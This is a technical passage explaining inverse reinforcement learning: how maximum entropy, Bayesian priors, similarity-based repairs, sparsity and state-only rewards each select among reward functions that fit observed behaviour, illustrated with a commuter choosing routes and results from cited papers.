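π(a given s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V is a soft maximum, a little higher than the best Q. This version takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes, so the connection is worth 0 and the traveller takes it 12% of the time. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two versions are identical when every action has only one possible outcome, as on the Pittsburgh road map.

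In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the corrected method, causal entropy, on a simulated helicopter. They made five flawed demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to a good controller. They learned a cost function from these demonstrations and built the best controller for it. Measured by the true costs, a controller built from maximum margin planning did poorly, because no cost function made the flawed flights optimal. The controller from causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. This result relied on the designers knowing in advance that the costs were quadratic in the helicopter's state and controls.

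### The rewards behind one noisy policy

Taking the logarithm of the equation for π, and writing v for the values V, gives back the entropy row of the table of feasible rewards, with noise level 1:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

The first term, log π(a|s), comes from the person's behaviour. It is close to zero for actions the person nearly always takes and very negative for rare ones. The second term subtracts the discounted value of the state the action is expected to lead to, because a person who acts to reach a good state needs less immediate reward. The third term adds the value of the current state, which cannot affect the choice because it is the same for every action there.

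Behaviour does not determine v. Cao and colleagues prove that each v gives exactly one reward function, so choosing a reward function means choosing v.

Suppose a person at home goes to the office 90% of the time and otherwise stays in. From the office the only action is to go home. With γ = 0.9 and home worth 0, two choices of v give:

| | Office worth 0 | Office worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going to the office | −0.11 | −9.11 |
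| Reward for staying at home | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Reward at the office | 0 | 10 |

The person in the first column slightly dislikes the trip, dislikes staying home more, and gets nothing from the office. The person in the second column hates the trip and loves the office. Both leave home nine times out of ten. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a simpler case, in which an agent that moves from one place to another may like the destination or dislike the place it left.

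Maximising entropy selects π, not v. It can choose between rewards that lead to different distributions with the same feature averages, but not between the two columns above, whose distributions are identical and so have the same entropy. The common description of the principle as a way to "break ties" between reward functions, which Gleave and Toyer use, is therefore misleading. The 2026 paper *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* is more careful, and treats the reward as something recovered only implicitly. Shehab and his co-authors see no general consensus on which of the remaining rewards to select, and add a preference of their own, such as for rewards that change as few times as possible.

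Most applications hide the problem by requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of listed features. Few functions v give a reward of that form, so a short list can leave only one possible reward. In that case, the designer selected the reward by choosing the features.

### The commuter on nine mornings out of ten

In the commuter example, two features still leave a choice. If the commuter takes A on 90% of mornings, the weights lie on the line from the first example, 2w_q − w_t = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. With only two routes, the 90% already fixes the whole distribution, so there is nothing for entropy to decide. The pairs of weights on the line disagree completely about the other town, where F is as quiet as E but faster:

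| Weights (w_q, w_t) | What selects them | Reward of F minus E | Chance that the commuter takes F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.88, −0.44) | Smallest Euclidean length | −1.32 | 21% |
| (1.10, 0) | Smallest sum of absolute weights | 0 | 50% |
| (2, 1.80) | Fixing w_q at 2 | 5.40 | over 99% |

A program that starts with both weights at zero and follows the procedure above returns the first row. Each step moves the weights in proportion to the difference between the observed and predicted averages. Both averages lie on the line between A and B, so every step is a multiple of (2, −1). Maximum margin also selects this direction under the Euclidean limit. The two rules have very different justifications, but both can send the assistant to the slow route because A happened to save less time than B.

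Other programs would give a different row. Ziebart and his co-authors trained their taxi model with an algorithm that tends to keep the sum of absolute weights small, which favours the second row for the commuter. A reader who knew only that someone had used "maximum entropy" could not predict which row would result.

The original commuter, who takes A every morning, causes a further problem because the formula gives an infinite gap, ln(1/0). Larger weights always make the observed mornings more probable, so the weights keep growing unless somebody adds a penalty on large weights or stops the program early.

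### Reading stakes from mistakes

An observer who uses the exponential formula converts error rates into differences in reward. If a commuter takes A on 60% of mornings, the observer infers a reward gap of 0.4. The inferred gap rises to 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. The observer therefore always interprets inconsistency as a sign that the person is close to indifferent.

This assumption is sensible for many everyday choices. People pick a slightly slower train more often than they board one to the wrong city. But some mistakes have little to do with what is at stake. Someone who forgets their heart medicine one day in ten also gets a gap of 2.2, so an observer using the formula would have to conclude that taking the medicine matters no more to them than route A matters to the commuter. If it mattered ten times as much, the formula predicts that they would forget about once in ten million years.

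The conversion also needs a noise level, which the formula fixes at 1 for every choice the person makes. Suppose the commuter chooses routes while half asleep, with a true noise level of 2, and chooses films while alert, with a noise level of 1. If they pick the better option 90% of the time in both cases, the true reward gap is 4.4 between the routes and 2.2 between the films. The observer infers 2.2 for both, and so will advise the commuter badly on how much quiet to give up for a good film. The conversion also gives larger numbers to consistent people than to erratic ones, so consistent people count for more when rewards are added across people.

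Any influence missing from the list of features ends up in the weights of the listed ones. If the commuter takes A because a friend rides it, the weights will still show a taste for quiet or a dislike of saving time, because noise and travel time are the only listed features that differ between A and B.

The most demanding assumption is that errors depend only on how much reward they lose. Perhaps the commuter takes B on one morning in ten because an old timetable lists it as the quieter route on alternate Fridays. They would always take A if they knew the timetable was wrong, but the observer will count the choices caused by this false belief as evidence that B is nearly as good. Observing more mornings gives a more precise estimate of how often they take A, which is 90% of the time, but doesn't show whether the other 10% comes from lapses, a false belief or a wish for variety. Given the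 averages, it is fair to call the distribution "least committed", but treating it as the choices of someone with a fixed reward function and random lapses assumes a good deal about the person.

### Two copies of the same bus

Because every path gets its own share of probability, the inferred reward depends on how many paths the observer counts. Suppose the bus company runs two identical services on route B under different numbers. The commuter takes A half the time and one of the two B buses the other half. The formula gives

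exp(reward of A) / [exp(reward of A) + 2 exp(reward of B)] = 1/2

so A must be better than B by ln 2, about 0.69. Yet a commuter who is indifferent between the routes might flip a coin between A and B and, if it lands on B, board whichever bus comes first. They would behave in exactly this way. With ten identical buses, the inferred gap would be ln 10, or 2.3, which is more than the gap inferred from nine mornings out of ten when B has a single bus.

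An example in the 2008 paper makes the same feature look like an advantage. Three equally good roads link two places, and two of them split only at a later junction. The maximum-entropy model gives each road a third. The Boltzmann model gives the separate road 50% and the other two 25% each, and the figures differ on the way back. Ziebart and colleagues reasonably criticize the Boltzmann model for this, since where the roads fork shouldn't affect how much a driver likes them. But if the two roads run side by side for most of the way, we would expect 50, 25 and 25 from an indifferent driver, and neither model accounts for how alike the roads are.

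Economists have known about the problem at least since a 1960 article by Gerard Debreu. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, brought a repair to robotics. They divide each path's share by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

probability of a path ∝ exp(reward) / (sum of its similarity to every available path, itself included)

Similarity is highest for paths with the same features and falls as their features move apart. Two identical B buses each have a total similarity of 2, so each counts half as much, and together they count as one. If a commuter takes A half the time, we then correctly infer that they are indifferent between A and B.

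Bobu's team tested the idea with an online study in which people chose a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two more paths on the right, similar to the first and just as short. The standard formula predicted that 23% of them would go left, and the repaired formula predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%. Only the difference from the standard prediction was statistically significant, though just 37 people saw the larger set. Those 37 also tended to favour one of the three right-hand paths, which neither formula predicted. The researchers attributed this to features they hadn't listed, such as distance from the obstacle.

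Crowding also affects how much an observer learns from a demonstration. The standard formula gives a path with many near neighbours a low probability under any weights, so the observer learns too little from seeing it demonstrated, and too much from a path with few neighbours. In simulations, each model inferred the true reward better when the simulated people behaved according to that model, so the case for the repair depends on how real people choose. A trial with twelve people guiding a robot arm that carried a mug gave mixed results. On one task, keeping the mug away from a laptop, the repair made inferences from a single demonstration more stable when the program compared it with 100 or fewer alternative paths. When the team pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the standard formula gave more stable inferences.

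For this repair, the designer has to judge what counts as similar. Suppose the two B buses have a similarity of s, from 0 to 1, and neither resembles A. If the commuter still takes A half the time, the inferred advantage of A is ln[2 / (1 + s)]. This is 0.69 if s is 0, 0.29 if s is one half, and 0 if s is 1. Bobu and her co-authors set the similarity scale automatically from the spread of the available paths, but the designer still has to choose the features that define that spread.

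Near-copies also distort reward models for language systems, which are fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the standard fitting method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others in the data. When people disagree, adding a copy can change the ranking. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer X to Y, 50% prefer X to Z, and 75% prefer Y to Z. X wins 55% of its comparisons on average and Y wins 57.5%, so Y comes first. If a copy of Y is added, X's average rises to 56.7%, because its 60% win rate against Y now counts twice. Y's average falls to 55%, because it ties with its copy at 50%. X now comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

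Their remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the data and more to distinctive ones. They prove that adding near-copies then has only a small effect on the learned reward. In a test with language models as the annotators, copies affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one. The proof assumes that each person gives nearly the same reward to answers that the chosen distance measure places close together. If the measure treats "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" as near-copies, the method will wrongly reduce their weight, even though the difference between them is important.

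## Bayesian priors: assuming some values are likelier before any evidence

Maximum margin and maximum entropy methods usually return one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that behaviour rarely contains enough information to identify just one. In their example, a person keeps taking an action that leads by chance to one of three places, and may be hoping to reach any of them. Bayesian IRL therefore gives every reward function a probability.

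### From prior to posterior

The designer starts with a prior, which is the probability of each reward function before anyone has seen any behaviour. The likelihood is the probability of the observed behaviour if a given reward function were the true one. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior:

posterior(R) ∝ prior(R) × probability of the behaviour given R

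The likelihood comes from the behaviour model. Ramachandran and Amir use Boltzmann rationality and multiply the probabilities of all the observed actions. Multiplying them assumes that the person follows the same policy throughout and isn't trying things out to learn about them. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer can use another behaviour model without changing the rest of the method.

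The commuter chooses route A on nine mornings out of ten. With a noise level of 1, the weights (1.6, 1) and (0.6, −1) both predict this rate. If the designer's prior makes the first pair 20 times as likely as the second, the first pair is still 20 times as likely after a thousand mornings, because each new morning multiplies both probabilities by the same number. The prior therefore breaks ties between reward functions that fit equally well, since the posterior keeps their prior proportions.

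When reward functions fit the choices unequally well, the noisy model, like maximum margin, leads an observer who never sees B chosen to conclude that A is much better. If the commuter takes A every morning, each choice has probability 73% under the weights (1, 1) and 95% under the weights (1, −1). After ten mornings, even prior odds become 14 to 1 in favour of (1, −1), under which the commuter dislikes saving time.

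There are too many reward functions to check one by one, so Ramachandran and Amir's program samples them. It starts at a random reward function and repeatedly tries a small change, which it accepts or rejects based on how probable the new reward function is compared with the current one. In the long run, the share of time it spends in each region approximates that region's posterior probability.

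### What the standard priors say about people

When they have no other information, Ramachandran and Amir assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. A designer who is "completely agnostic" can use a uniform prior, which makes every reward between two limits equally likely. The limits are hard to avoid because the feasible set is unbounded and has no average if every reward in it counts equally.

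Gaussian and Laplace priors put most of the probability near zero, so they describe a person who is nearly indifferent to most things. Strong preferences are much rarer under the Gaussian prior, where a reward at least four standard deviations from zero occurs about once in 16,000 draws, compared with about once in 290 under the Laplace prior. The Gaussian prior therefore suits a person with many mild preferences, and the Laplace prior one with a few strong attachments.

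For tasks with a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Beta prior with peaks at the lowest and highest rewards. They want it to represent a world in which most states are worth little and a few are worth a lot. But their formula is symmetric, so high rewards are as likely as low ones, and a person whose rewards followed this prior would have goals in about half of all states. Readers can find this mistake easily because the paper states the prior explicitly.

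They also built a prior for adventure games in which the player collects treasure and avoids guards. The prior links the rewards of situations that differ in one fact, such as whether a door is locked, because such situations are likely to be worth similar amounts. In games they generated, this prior recovered the rewards more accurately than the uniform and Gaussian priors did.

A prior can also describe how people differ. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) sorts people into types with different reward functions, without fixing the number of types in advance. Under its prior, a new person either joins an existing type, with probability proportional to the type's size, or starts a new one. If nine commuters like saving time and one likes a long ride, then before anyone sees the next commuter choose a route, that commuter is nine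 times as likely to join the time-saving type as the long-ride type.

Many designers don't put knowledge about the task into the prior. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) both mention that a prior can contain such knowledge, but use a uniform one.

### The commuter under four priors

Suppose again that the commuter is a perfect optimiser who always takes A, so that the evidence is the inequality 2w_q ≥ w_t. The likelihood is one for weights that satisfy it and zero for the rest. The posterior is then the prior with the excluded weights removed:

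| Prior for each weight | Average weights after the evidence | Average reward of F minus E | Assistant takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | (0.46, −0.17) | −0.50 | E |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | (0.61, 0.44) | 1.33 | F |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | (0.71, −0.36) | −1.07 | E |
| Laplace, mean 0, scale 1 | (0.89, −0.56) | −1.67 | E |

In the first row, the inequality cuts the square of possible weights in half, and (0.46, −0.17) is the centre of the remaining half. The average of w_t is negative because, whatever w_q is, the evidence can only rule out high values of w_t. The same argument applies to any prior that treats the two weights as independent and gives w_t an average of zero. Choosing such a prior to stay neutral about saving time therefore commits the designer to the slow route.

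The inference is sound, because someone who picks a slower route is a little less likely to care about speed. Under the first prior, the probability that the commuter likes saving time falls from 50% to 37.5%. The mistake is starting at 50%, since hardly anyone believes that half of all commuters want a longer journey.

Whether the assistant takes F depends on how confident the designer is that the commuter likes saving time. Let p be the prior probability that the commuter does, and let the strength of that like or dislike be uniform from 0 to 1. If the weight on quiet is still uniform from −1 to 1, the assistant takes F when p is more than two thirds. The best argument for Bayesian IRL is that two people who disagree about the assistant can trace their disagreement to a number and look for evidence about it.

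The second row also leads the assistant to choose F, but by a worse method, because it gives zero probability to every commuter who likes a long ride. Zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero, so no evidence can change it. Syed and Schapire's rule has the same problem when it forbids negative weights. With p at 95%, the assistant still chooses F at first, but seeing the commuter choose E over F on one morning is enough to correct it.

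The posterior also shows what the assistant doesn't know. In the first row, E still has a 37.5% chance of being the wrong choice. The assistant could ask the commuter whether they like to arrive sooner. It needn't ask about quiet, because E and F are equally quiet. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using posteriors for this purpose, and for finding policies that do reasonably well under many of the remaining reward functions.

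### The most probable reward or the average one

A program that needs a single reward function can choose the most probable one under the posterior. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) showed that this choice reproduces many older rules. The log posterior is, up to a constant, the log likelihood plus the log prior. Older methods often maximise a score for fitting the behaviour minus a penalty on the weights, which has the same form. A squared penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, a penalty on absolute values to a Laplace prior, and no penalty to a uniform prior.

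With a suitable measure of fit, maximum margin planning without its loss term chooses the reward that is most probable under a Gaussian prior. The maximum entropy method and Syed and Schapire's method both correspond to uniform priors. Ramachandran and Amir had already matched Ng and Russell's linear programme for a fully known policy to a Laplace prior.

If the commuter takes A every morning and the likelihood is Boltzmann, the most probable weights point towards (1, −1) under the uniform prior on [−1, 1], (2, −1) under the Gaussian prior and (1, 0) under the Laplace prior. Maximum margin selected the same three directions under its three limits on the size of the weights. If we assume perfect optimisation instead, all feasible weights fit equally well, so the most probable weights under the Gaussian or Laplace prior are (0, 0), which brings back the zero reward. Under the uniform prior,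 all feasible weights inside the limits are equally probable.

Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average reward function, because a posterior often has several separate peaks and the highest may not represent the rest. Choi and Kim object that the average includes reward functions that contradict the behaviour. They describe five places in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right 60% of the time and left 40% of the time, and the other always returns to the left end. The expert tries to move right from every place. Even with priors centred on the true rewards, the best policy for the average reward contradicted the expert at the left end by choosing the action that returns there. With a uniform prior, it contradicted the expert in two places. The best policy for the most probable reward matched the expert's in both cases.

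The posterior average may not fit the behavior exactly, because the noisy likelihood leaves some probability on reward functions that fit badly. If the posterior contains only reward functions that fit exactly, their average also fits exactly, because the feasible set is convex.

Choi and Kim also tested how much the prior matters, in grid worlds whose true weights they had drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They looked for the most probable weights under the correct Gaussian prior and under a uniform one. With 36 features, the weights learned under the uniform prior were more than five times as far from the true ones (4.45 against 0.83), but the resulting policy did just as well, with a loss of 0.13 against 0.16. With 576 features, the loss was 1.06 under the uniform prior and 0.40 under the correct one. Part of the distance between the learned and true weights may be a harmless difference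 in scale. Choi and Kim also tested the policies in the same grid where they had observed the expert, and a wrong reward function can still produce the right behaviour there.

### Why planners use the average reward

The average has a stronger justification when the aim is to act well. Regret is how much reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for the same reward function. An assistant that doesn't know the true reward function can try to minimise its expected regret:

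average over R of [value of the best policy for R − value of the chosen policy under R]

The first term doesn't depend on the chosen policy, so only the second matters. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy collects it. So averaging the policy's value over many reward functions gives the same result as computing its value once under the average reward function. The policy with the lowest expected regret is therefore the best policy for the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved this in 2007, and Lazzati and Metelli extend it to new environments and to planning under constraints.

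In this argument, a gain exactly offsets an equally large loss, which a cautious assistant might not accept. Reward functions with larger numbers also have more influence. Suppose the assistant assigns 90% probability to the weights (1, 1) and 10% to (1, −10). The average w_t is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the assistant takes E, even though it is 90% sure that the commuter prefers F. The behaviour of a perfect optimiser contains no information about scale, so the −10 can only have come from the prior.

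### A cube of rewards favours some policies

Lazzati and Metelli prove that even the uniform prior, which seems the natural choice for someone with no information, favours some behaviour over other behaviour. They consider a world with two states, which we can think of as a person's home and a town. The person may stay at home, where there is one thing to do each day, or move permanently to the town, where there are two. The rewards for these three activities and for the day of the move are each uniform from −1 to 1, so the possible reward functions fill a four-dimensional cube.

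If γ is close to 1, the day of the move hardly matters, and the best life is the one with the highest of the three daily rewards. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so the person stays at home with probability 1/3 and moves with probability 2/3. A full policy also specifies what the person would do in town, which makes four policies. The two that stay each get 1/6 of the cube and the two that move each get 1/3, whereas treating all four policies equally would give each 1/4.

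Lazzati and Metelli conclude that the cube contains prior knowledge that the designer doesn't have. This is debatable, because a town with more activities is more likely to have one the person enjoys. With ten activities in town, the uniform prior gives staying at home a probability of 1/11. If all policies were equally likely, staying would have a probability of 1/2 however many activities the town had.

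The bias also depends on the environment. For perfect optimisers, Lazzati and Metelli show that it disappears when averaged over all possible environments, but a real person lives in only one. For noisy behaviour, it remains even after averaging. With one state, two actions and a noise level of 1, the cube is a square with sides of length 2, and the reward functions that produce a 50–50 policy form its diagonal, which is about 2.83 long. Those that produce a policy taking one action a third of the time form a line only about 1.85 long. No reward function in the square produces a policy that takes one action more than 88% of the time, because the two rewards can differ by at most 2.

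### Making every policy equally likely

To remove the bias, Lazzati and Metelli limit the state values and the gaps between actions, which together determine the rewards. For a perfect optimiser, each feasible reward function corresponds to one choice of state values and gaps. The volume of the set of reward functions behind a policy is therefore the volume of the allowed values and gaps, multiplied by a stretching factor that depends on the policy.

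In the example with γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.01 for a policy that stays at home and 0.1 for one that moves. Lazzati and Metelli compensate by allowing state values up to 10 for the first and about 3.2 for the second, in units the designer chooses. There are two states, so the volumes are proportional to 0.01 × 10² and 0.1 × 3.2², both about 1. A uniform prior over the enlarged set therefore makes all four policies equally likely. For the noisy models, the factor is the same for every policy, so one limit on the values is enough, provided the limit on the gaps allows every policy under consideration.

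This equality requires the odd assumption that people who stay at home may have state values three times as large as those of people who move. Lazzati and Metelli describe the prior as a mathematical tool that avoids both picking an arbitrary feasible reward and planning for the worst one. They do not claim that real rewards have this distribution.

A prior that makes policies equally likely in one environment may not do so in another. In one example, staying and moving start out equally likely when both lead to the same state. Suppose that in a new environment moving leads to the other state, and that the limit on the gaps is twice the limit on average reward per step. The same prior then gives staying a probability of 1/3 and moving 2/3. A designer who wants to transfer behaviour between environments must therefore decide in which one the policies should be equally likely.

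### The average reward repeats what the person did

With these priors, the average of the feasible reward functions has a simple formula. After a harmless rescaling, Lazzati and Metelli obtain:

| Behaviour model | Average reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | 1 if the person takes a in s, 0 if they take another action, 1/k if they never visit s |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π(a given s) |
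| Boltzmann rationality | log [π(a given s) / probability of the likeliest action in s] |

Here k is the number of actions, and the two noisy formulas assume that the person visits every state. The state values are free, so for every reward function in which the office is worth 10, there is another in which it is worth −10. These values cancel in the average, leaving only the comparison of actions.

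These values also allowed a reward function to explain behaviour by its results. Averaging over many possible purposes leaves a person with no purpose beyond the actions themselves. Someone who leaves home for the office nine times out of ten might hate the trip and love the office, but under the entropy model's average reward, the office itself doesn't matter. Under perfect optimisation, the average is the solution Cao and colleagues mention, in which the person simply wants to take the actions they took.

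Lazzati and Metelli prove that, if the behaviour model is correct, the best policy for the average reward is also best for the true reward in the original environment. Learning the average reward also takes few demonstrations. For example, if a perfect optimiser visits 20 states and reaches the rarest of them in a tenth of the demonstrations, about 60 sufficiently long demonstrations are enough to recover the average reward exactly with 95% confidence, even if the environment's dynamics are unknown.

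The average reward doesn't help the commuter's assistant choose between E and F in the other town. The commuter has never faced that choice, so E and F each get a reward of 1/2. The average reward has no features, such as quiet or time saved, that the assistant could use to apply the commuter's preferences from one town in the other.

### Reversed controls

Lazzati and Metelli tested the average rewards in a 10-by-10 grid where the expert could move in four directions or stay put. One expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped, and another acted partly at random. In the new environment, all four movement controls were reversed, so pressing "right" moved the agent left, and some runs also had forbidden cells.

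In both cases, the agent tried to replay the expert's actions in the cells where the expert had used them. It behaved similarly to a policy built to match the expert's mix of cells and actions as closely as the new controls allowed. The main difference was that the agent treated all the cells the expert had visited alike, while the matching policy favoured the most visited ones. When forbidden cells blocked the way, the matching policy and an agent with γ = 0.99 went around them, but an agent with γ = 0.9 settled for nearby cells that the expert had visited.

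To see what replaying can mean, suppose the expert pressed "right" in three cells in a row and "stay" in the fourth. The expert never visited the cells outside the row, so any action in them earns 1/5. An agent starts in the first cell with reversed controls. With γ = 0.7, its best plan is to press "right", which moves it left out of the row, then step back in and repeat this forever. This plan earns 2.2, while walking to the fourth cell and staying there earns 1.1. With γ = 0.95, the totals are 12.2 and 17.1, so the agent walks to the fourth cell and stays.

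The impatient agent has failed completely if the expert wanted to be in the fourth cell, but it has done well if the expert was practising the "right" button. Lazzati and Metelli didn't score their agents against a true reward function, so their simulations show how the agents behave but don't test whether an expert would want that behaviour. The alternatives looked worse. An agent that planned with a randomly chosen feasible reward behaved in a way that had little to do with the demonstrations, and one that directly copied the expert's button presses often wandered with no apparent aim.

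The noisy versions also assume that every cell the expert never visited is very bad. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the program gives each action in an unvisited cell a probability of one in a million, which makes its reward about −14. An agent that starts outside the expert's cells therefore hurries to reach them. But the expert may not have visited the other cells simply because they were out of the way.

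### Even over rewards, policies or motives

An "uninformative" prior spreads probability evenly over one quantity, which usually makes it uneven over others. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) makes the link between rewards and policies explicit by using one distribution over reward functions and another over policies given each reward function, which together determine how likely each policy is overall. A designer who chooses a uniform prior over rewards and a behaviour model therefore also fixes the probabilities of the policies, which may not be equal.

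Whether a prior is uniform over rewards depends on how the designer writes them down. Suppose the designer fixes the commuter's weight on quiet at 1, since scale is arbitrary, and makes w_t uniform from −1 to 1. All of these weights are feasible, so the average w_t stays at zero and the assistant is indifferent between E and F. By contrast, it chose E when both weights were uniform over the same range.

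A prior that is uniform over policies depends on how the designer counts them. If route A has one bus and route B has the two identical buses from the earlier example, there are three policies, and two of them use B. The prior then gives route B a probability of 2/3, only because buses with different numbers count as separate policies.

Motives seem the most relevant of the three for an assistant that has to guess what someone wants. The commuter may take A for the quiet, for the long ride, to sit with a friend or out of habit. Treating these motives as equally likely gives each one 25%, but splitting "for the quiet" into "to sleep" and "to think" would raise quiet's total to 40%. We would do better to find out how common each motive is. If a survey found that 95% of commuters like saving time, the designer could use that figure as p, and the assistant would take F. It would also take F for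 the reader who likes a long ride, at least until that reader had a chance to choose E.

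## Simplicity: assuming short, sparse or outcome-only values

A designer who has no survey of commuters' motives can still prefer the simplest reward function that fits. Suppose a commuter chose between a quiet route and a noisy one in each of 20 towns and took the quiet one every time. Someone flipping a coin would do this about once in a million tries, so a single weight on quiet that explains all 20 choices probably reflects something real about the commuter. A reward function with a separate number for each of the 40 routes would also fit, but it would have fitted any other 20 choices just as well, and it makes no prediction about a 21st town.

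One reason to prefer simple rewards is to avoid overfitting. Another is that a compact reward should carry over to new settings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes a related point from Ng and Russell (2000), that a reward function is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. For example, the two-word reward "likes quiet" can explain a policy that covers every town with a bus.

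"Simple" can mean that a reward function has few non-zero weights, that it has a short description, or that it depends on only some of the facts, such as the state a person is in. A reward function can be simple in one of these senses but not the others. For example, a reward of 1 for whatever the person did in each state is short to describe once we know the policy, but it has a non-zero entry for every state and depends on actions.

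### Few non-zero weights

The commuter who always takes A could have any weights that satisfy 2w_q ≥ w_t. The weights (1, 0) describe someone who likes quiet, and (0, −1) describe someone who dislikes saving time. Each uses one feature, so counting features doesn't favor either, but they have different implications for the assistant. Under the first, E and F are equally good, and under the second, E is better.

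Preferring explanations with fewer features rules out the commuter most people have in mind. Someone who likes saving time and still takes A must also like quiet, which makes two non-zero weights. Under a one-feature explanation, the assistant never chooses F. If fewer features are always better, the zero reward wins because it uses none.

Searching for the fewest non-zero weights is slow when there are many features, so programs usually minimise the sum of absolute weights instead. For the commuter who takes A on 90% of mornings, this gave (1.10, 0). If the designer measures time in units a third as large, A saves 3 and B saves 6. The routes then differ more in time saved than in quiet, and the answer becomes (0, −0.73). The inferred preference changes from liking quiet to disliking time savings only because the units changed. The result also depends on which features the designer lists.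 If the designer had listed a single feature called "convenience", equal to quiet plus time saved, one weight would explain the commuter's choice and lead the assistant to choose F.

Shehab and colleagues apply sparsity to change over time by preferring rewards that switch as few times as possible. Their algorithm starts at the last time step and extends one constant reward backwards until no constant reward fits, then starts a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches in a reasonable time, which is unusual for a sparsity problem.

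In a test on a simulated agent in a 5-by-5 grid, the agent's reward switched five times in 50 steps. The algorithm found all five switches when given the agent's exact policy or 8 million demonstrations. It found an average of 3.5 with 1 million demonstrations and 1.1 with 200,000, and it never found more than the true number. When data are limited, the rule makes people look more constant than they are, and a commuter whose taste for quiet grows a little every week may appear to have changed their mind once.

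Their other rule looks for few features without requiring the designer to list them. Write the reward at each time step as a column of numbers and put the columns side by side. The rank of this table is the number of features needed to build every column. Minimising rank is hard, so the program minimises a convex substitute, the sum of the table's singular values. In the test, the agent wanted to be at home or near water, in proportions that drifted over time. The program recovered both features, and the researchers then planned with the learned rewards in two altered grids. The scores measure how well each resulting policy predicts an agent with the true reward, and closer to zero is better:

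| Policy | Grid with new walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Lowest-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Earlier method with drifting weights | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Maximum entropy, one constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The lowest-rank reward did very well, but the researchers had built the true reward from two features, so the low-rank assumption was correct by design. With new walls, the other two learned rewards did worse than repeating the old policy, so learning a reward doesn't guarantee better transfer than imitation.

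### Rewards that depend only on the state

A different kind of simplicity restricts what the reward may depend on. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) wanted rewards that still work when actions have new effects. In their example, button a leads to a good place and button b to a bad one. An observer who sees someone always press a could infer a reward of +1 for pressing a and −1 for pressing b. If the wires are then swapped, an agent with this reward keeps pressing a and ends up in the bad place. If the reward depended on the place instead, the agent would switch to b.

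Their remedy is to let the inferred reward depend only on the current state. This removes potential shaping because shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward, and the result depends on the current state alone only if Φ is the same at every state the person could reach next. If home leads to either the office or the gym, those two must have the same Φ. If the station leads to either the gym or the park, the park must have that Φ too. When links like these connect all the states, Φ is the same everywhere and shaping can add only a constant.

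Fu and his co-authors call this requirement the decomposability condition. It fails if, for example, morning states lead only to evening states and vice versa. Then no morning state is linked to an evening state, so the two groups can have different potentials.

The restriction settles the earlier example of the person who leaves home for the office 90% of the time, and who might love the office or get nothing from it. If the reward at home must be the same whether the person goes or stays, then with γ = 0.9

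log 0.9 − 0.9 × v(office) = log 0.1 − 0.9 × v(home)

so v(office) exceeds v(home) by 2.44, and the reward at the office exceeds the reward at home by 4.74. Only a constant is still free.

Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), trains two programs against each other. A discriminator tries to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, and the learner changes its policy to fool it. The discriminator's score for a step is

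g(state) + γh(next state) − h(state)

where g is the inferred reward and h absorbs any shaping. If training succeeds completely, this score equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking that action, which under the entropy model is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Fu and colleagues prove that g is then the true reward plus a constant, provided that the true reward depends only on the state, the states are all linked and every action has one certain outcome.

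In their first experiment, on small random environments, the state-only version recovered the true reward and transferred perfectly. When the reward could also depend on actions, a policy trained on it in a new environment was only slightly better than random. They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained for the damaged ant on the state-only reward learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, and one copied from the healthy ant scored −59.

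The restriction also lowers performance. In a plain imitation test with a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840 and the expert 1,811. The drop was much smaller on three other tasks.

### Wanting the office or wanting the trip

A state-only reward assumes that people care only about where they are, not how they got there or what they do along the way. Suppose the person who leaves home nine times out of ten really likes moving about, so that staying put anywhere gives them about 2.25 less reward than making a trip. This explains their behaviour as well as the state-only reward does. If the office then installs beds and lets the person stay overnight, the state-only reward predicts that they will stay about 99% of the time, but a person who likes trips would stay about 10% of the time.

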